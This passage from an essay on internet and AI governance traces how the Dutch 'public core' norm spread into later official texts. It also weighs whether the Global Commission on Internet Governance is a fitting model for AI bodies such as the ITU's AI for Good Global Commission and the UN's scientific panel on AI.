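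The two commissions had many members in common, but the idea behind this norm was in print before *One Internet*. On 31 March 2015 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent body that advises the Dutch government, presented Koenders with a report on the subject. *The public core of the internet* (Broeders, 2015), published in English that April, argued that the internet's main protocols and infrastructure benefit everyone, so governments should treat them as a neutral zone and not interfere with them for national ends. Its examples of harmful interference go beyond sabotage to include censorship through the domain name system and back doors in commercial software, which the commissioners dealt with separately.

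The Commission issued its Hague statement, *Toward a Social Compact for Digital Privacy and Security* (2015), in the same month. The statement doesn't include the norm on core infrastructure, which the Commission first published in its final report. The Dutch council therefore published the norm more than a year before the Commission did. The Hague statement was mainly about privacy and data security, so the omission doesn't prove that no commissioner had thought of the norm.

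It is harder to establish where the commissioners got their version. The chapter of *One Internet* that proposes it has no endnotes and credits nobody. They may have taken it from the Dutch report, but they also had another model. A 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts listed 11 norms for states, including one that protects critical infrastructure, and the commissioners wrote that a few of these norms were worth repeating in slightly different language. Broeders had the most to gain from claiming that the Commission had followed him, but he wrote only that its recommendation "resonates" with the Dutch idea. He in turn drew on DeNardis, the Commission's director of research, for the distinction between governing the internet and using the internet's architecture to govern other things.

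The wording of later texts also suggests Dutch influence. The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 describes the public core as the internet's "main protocols and infrastructure, which are a global public good", almost word for word the Dutch council's formula. The emphasis on availability and integrity appeared at a workshop that the Dutch foreign ministry held in 2016 to prepare for talks at the UN. *One Internet* refers instead to cyber weapons and core infrastructure, language that was not widely adopted.

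Broeders and Sukumar (2024), in *Core concerns*, follow the norm through the official texts that took it up.

| Year | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Dutch International Cyber Strategy | A commitment to protecting the public core |
| 2018 | Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace | The GCSC's norm, in a non-binding declaration that 81 states later endorsed |
| 2019 | EU Cybersecurity Act | A duty for the EU's cybersecurity agency to support the security of the public core |
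| 2021 | Reports of two UN groups on cybersecurity | Agreement to protect the internet's general availability and integrity |
| 2022 | EU directive on network security (NIS2) | A call for national policies that sustain the public core, including undersea cables |
| 2022 | Declaration for the Future of the Internet | A promise by more than 65 states not to undermine the internet's essential technical infrastructure |

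The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Statement on the interpretation of the norm on non-interference* (2021) says that the Paris Call and the EU act fully integrate its concept. It says only that the UN reports endorse "fundamental components" of the norm.

The Commission contributed to this mostly through its former members. They helped lead the GCSC, which turned a Dutch proposal into a usable norm, and one of them, Schaake, was in the European Parliament when it passed the Cybersecurity Act. Working together on *One Internet* may well have prepared them for this. But the Dutch government was involved in nearly every step. It sponsored the Commission, received its own council's report, helped found the GCSC and submitted the norm to the UN talks of 2016–2017, which ended without agreement. The norm would probably have developed in much the same way if the Commission had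 never met.

States have also disagreed about what the norm means. Russia used the phrase "public core" in a 2021 proposal at the ITU to argue for a treaty that would put governments in charge of the internet's critical resources, roughly the opposite of what the Dutch council and the Commission wanted. The GCSC responded that September with its statement defending the multi-stakeholder model. In the UN talks, Singapore suggested calling the core "supranational" infrastructure, but the United States, Estonia, France and Japan objected that all of it lies on some state's territory.

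Broeders and Sukumar conclude that the norm's value so far "is political, but not legal". The war in Ukraine has tested the norm. Russia has diverted internet traffic meant for occupied Ukrainian territory through its own networks, and ICANN refused Ukraine's request to revoke Russian domains such as .ru. The EU and the G7 left internet access out of their sanctions on Russia in 2022. Broeders and Sukumar welcome that restraint but warn that a change in the political climate could undo it more easily than it could undo a legal rule.

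## The Commission as a model for AI commissions

The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation mentioned the Commission in a June 2019 report on how governments, companies and civil society could work together on digital technology. The panel wrote that "broad initiatives" had often raised the need for stronger cooperation, and named NETmundial, the Commission and the Web Foundation's Contract for the Web. In the chapter, which the Internet Governance Forum posted online for comment, the panel did not describe how the Commission worked or suggest that anyone copy it. The sentence that names the Commission also lists an International Panel on AI that Canada and France had recently announced, but the UN panel drew no connection between the two.

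Proposals for AI bodies that name the Commission as their template are hard to find. Some later bodies resemble it, with well-known members, a broad subject and no legal power, but this is weak evidence that they copied it, because the format is much older. Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, led a similar group on world development in the late 1970s.

Hall and Schaake, who both served on the Commission, were also members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from October 2023 to September 2024. According to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the UN's new scientific panel on AI came directly from a recommendation by a high-level UN body. Hall and Schaake may have brought lessons from the Commission to the advisory body, but they were two of its roughly forty members.

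### The precedents that AI proposals name

Ho and colleagues proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Despite the name, it would be a scientific panel, a group of experts who assess evidence for governments and usually do not prescribe policy. Its possible models include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a similar platform for biodiversity and the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel on the ozone layer. It would examine questions such as how regulation affects innovation, who benefits from AI and how to manage capabilities that people could also use to do harm.

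In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, as Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). A government that has approved a summary will find it harder to dismiss the findings later. Governments had no such role in the Commission, whose members could finish their text more easily because no government had to approve it. But that also made the text easier for governments to ignore.

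Other writers have looked for precedents outside internet governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the International Civil Aviation Organization, the physics laboratory CERN, financial standard-setters and arms control agreements among the precedents in the literature. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes lessons from the World Health Organization's system for reporting and containing outbreaks. In the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions, based on seven models.

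Most of these precedents are permanent organisations, and several can set rules or check whether states follow them. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) takes one model from internet governance, but uses ICANN rather than the Commission. Its other models include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

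The recent body most similar to the Commission is the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July 2026. Its *Strategic Overview* names as its model the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, founded in 2010 to promote internet access, according to the ITU's *UN Broadband Commission marks 15 years of promoting global connectivity* (2025). The ITU had an obvious reason to prefer a body it had helped create, and little reason to credit the Commission, whose members had opposed moving internet governance into a UN agency.

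The Broadband Commission's record gives mixed support for the commission format. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, credits it with fifteen yearly reports, more than seventy policy recommendations and a lasting project to connect schools. But when it concluded in 2025, it had missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting everyone online. Only 36 per cent of people in Africa use the internet. The Broadband Commission had fifteen years, a UN secretariat and measurable goals, all of which the Commission lacked, and it still could not close the gap in internet access through advocacy.

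### Three bodies compared

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal basis than either commission. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out how the panel works. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) has the fullest list of that commission's members. Marc Benioff, who heads the software company Salesforce, co-chairs the commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda.

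| | The Commission | AI for Good Global Commission | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Two think tanks, CIGI and Chatham House | The ITU convenes it | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Members | 29, about half of them former politicians, diplomats or senior officials | 44 founding members, 27 of them from companies or investment firms | 40 experts, with at most two of any nationality or affiliation |
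| Company role | Some companies were sponsors; no serving executive of a big American platform was a member | Executives hold most of the seats and one of the two chairs | Company employees may serve but must disclose conflicts of interest |
| Evidence base | About 50 research papers and two opinion surveys | International data, scientific research and lessons from earlier technologies | Existing research, which the panel reviews |
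| Addressee | Governments, companies and engineers | Governments, companies and others, through "calls to action" | Governments, at a yearly UN dialogue on AI |
| Duration | 29 months | Yearly meetings, with no end date set at launch | Three-year terms, to February 2029 |
| Follow-up | None of its own, though five members joined the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace | Initiatives to accompany the calls to action | Annual reports and up to two updates a year to the General Assembly |

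The AI for Good Global Commission gives companies a far larger role than the Commission did. Its members include Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, but it has nobody from OpenAI or Meta. If these executives agreed on something, they could put it into practice without waiting for a government. But they are also advising on their own regulation, since one of the group's tasks, according to its *About Us* page, is to examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" for responsible AI.

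The eight national leaders and ministers come from Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. Munga sees an opportunity for African countries because they have the largest group of policymakers. But neither the US nor the Chinese government is represented, although most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries. The Commission had a similar gap, since it wrote norms for states but had no member from Russia or mainland China.

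Civil society groups objected within days of the launch. In the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL)'s *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), 37 organisations and 11 individuals complained of an "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation". They reminded Bogdan-Martin that the ITU had helped sustain the multi-stakeholder model within the UN, and they cited the NETmundial principles of 2014. They wanted seats for independent members and a regular way to contribute from outside, because organisers too often invited them only to observe, or to comment after priorities were settled. They also asked how the new body would fit in with the scientific panel and the UN dialogue.

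The membership list supports them. Only two of the AI for Good Global Commission's 44 members come from foundations or non-profit groups, and none is listed as a university academic. An earlier version of the *About Us* page included civil society among the groups the Commission brings together. The later version leaves it out but adds that new commissioners will join, so the balance may change.

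One of the signatories was the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), which Esterhuysen led while serving on the Commission. The APC had also been among the groups behind a letter from Global Partners Digital (2023) asking the UN to guarantee civil society a place on its AI advisory body. The Commission's outreach was limited, as Quaynor admitted, but on this point it did better than its successor at the ITU.

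The scientific panel raises the opposite worry, that it may not stay independent of companies and governments. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that these countries wanted governments to have some say in administering the panel and choosing its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at big American technology firms.

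### The case for an AI commission of this kind

As with the internet in 2014, companies own most AI technology, its effects cross borders, and states disagree about who should set the rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how opening the UN's yearly dialogue on AI to every country makes it legitimate but also makes substantive agreement harder. The Commission needed agreement among only 29 people, and they reached it on encryption.

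An independent commission can also start without a treaty or a vote. UN member states decided to create a scientific panel in September 2024, settled its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, almost 17 months after the first decision. CIGI and Chatham House named 25 members on the day they announced the Commission. The AI for Good Global Commission, which has a UN agency's backing but needed no General Assembly vote, met six days after its launch.

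Even so, the United States objected to the scientific panel. The Inquirer quotes an American representative, Lovelace, as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". A private commission doesn't require governments to cede authority, so it can at least bring together people from countries whose governments will not cooperate, though it can't make those governments listen.

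An AI commission could also recommend policy, unlike the scientific panel. The General Assembly told the panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its experts can describe a danger but are not supposed to recommend a law against it. Munga suggests that the AI for Good Global Commission take the panel's yearly findings and work out what to do about them. This is probably the best use for such a body. The Commission had to organise its own research as well as write recommendations, but an AI commission could leave much of the research to the panel.

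Military AI is another gap, because the General Assembly restricted both the panel and the dialogue to civilian uses. The Commission could propose a limit on cyber weapons because no state had written its mandate. In 2023 the Dutch government, a co-founder of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, set up a separate commission on the military use of AI.

After the UN panel on digital cooperation reported in 2019, a commentator for the APC made a more general case for small groups. The commentator argued that formal negotiations rarely produce fresh thinking and that internet insiders dominate the discussion elsewhere, so a group with some unfamiliar members might restart a stalled debate. This argument supports choosing members from outside the usual circle, which the Commission only partly did.

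### Where the analogy is weak

The Commission's founders wanted to defend technical bodies that already worked, and the 2019 UN panel still considered the technical side of digital cooperation "generally well-established". Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, has no equivalent of the Internet Engineering Task Force or ICANN. A few companies decide what to build and when to release it, under laws that differ from place to place. The Commission could recommend improving existing institutions without creating a new one. An AI commission that gave the same advice would mostly leave these decisions to the companies.

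Incentives differ too. Network operators gain by following the common protocols, but an AI company that delays a powerful model for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival that does not. AI companies therefore have less reason to follow voluntary norms, at least where those norms would slow them down. Voluntary norms might work better for technical standards that let different companies' systems work together, since everyone gains by adopting those.

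The small number of companies could help, because a commission would have fewer people to persuade. Some industry leaders have even asked for outside expertise. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a new organisation to inform policymakers and the public.

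But even if companies and governments agree to a limit, each will want to know that the others are keeping it. The Commission's members rejected a treaty on cyber weapons because nobody could verify compliance. With AI, someone would have to check what companies are training in their data centres and what the resulting models can do, and act against any company that broke the rules. Commissioners can recommend inspections and penalties, but they have no power to enter a data centre or fine anyone. Proposals modelled on the IAEA at least address verification and enforcement.

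The Commission's record gives little reason to expect that advice alone would be enough. CIGI could not show a clear effect on policy, and the members asked only for more study of algorithms, the subject closest to AI. The UN panel on digital cooperation had an advantage because the Secretary-General could act on its report. According to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, that report became the basis for the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation a year later. People the panel consulted had complained that existing arrangements produced too few tangible results and too little follow-up.

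A new commission would also have trouble standing out. Munga counts four bodies or forums with similar AI agendas that met in Geneva in July 2026. The ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports that the AI for Good Global Commission, after its first meeting there, called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, which hardly anyone would dispute. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) said the group would probably struggle to reach concrete goals on regulation and might have the most success in bringing AI to people without internet access. In that case, its work as well as its form would resemble the Broadband Commission's.

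### The problem of speed

The Commission published its final report 29 months after its launch. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. At that rate, the length would double about eight times in 29 months, growing roughly 250-fold. If AI could do one-hour tasks when a commission first met, it could do tasks of more than six working weeks by the time the report came out.

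The scientific panel gives a slower rate, a doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, growth over 29 months would be about 18-fold to 150-fold. The trend may slow down or speed up, and METR's tasks are largely about software. Even 18-fold growth would make a report's description of AI badly out of date.

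An AI commission's recommendations might last longer if they did not depend on what current models can do. Advice on who should sit on an oversight body, or on protecting employees who report dangers, depends little on how long a task AI can complete. A list of jobs that a model may do without supervision would need revising as models' abilities changed. The Global Commission on Internet Governance had trouble keeping up with the internet, which changed more slowly than AI.

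An AI commission could publish before it finishes its work, as the Commission did. The Commission issued its statement in The Hague about 15 months after its launch. At METR's rate, the length of task AI can complete would grow about 18-fold in that time. Later UN bodies have moved faster. The AI advisory body that began work in October 2023 published an interim report that December (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024, *AI Global Governance*). According to the United Nations, the scientific panel had its preliminary report ready for governments in July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. The length of task would grow about two and a half times in that period at METR's rate.

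The panel can also publish short briefs on a single subject between its annual reports. Its first, released on 21 September 2026, was about an incident at OpenAI that summer, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A commission could do the same if its founders gave it a narrower mandate. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, whose subject was much smaller than the Commission's, published its main norm in its first year.

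Working quickly has drawbacks, though. Oweke points out that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, while the IPCC's six- or seven-year cycle leaves time for extensive review. A commission that seeks consensus also needs time for its members to change their minds. The Commission's members met for almost a year before issuing their statement on encryption. An AI commission could publish facts within weeks by relying on the scientific panel, but it could not count on reaching a difficult agreement that quickly.
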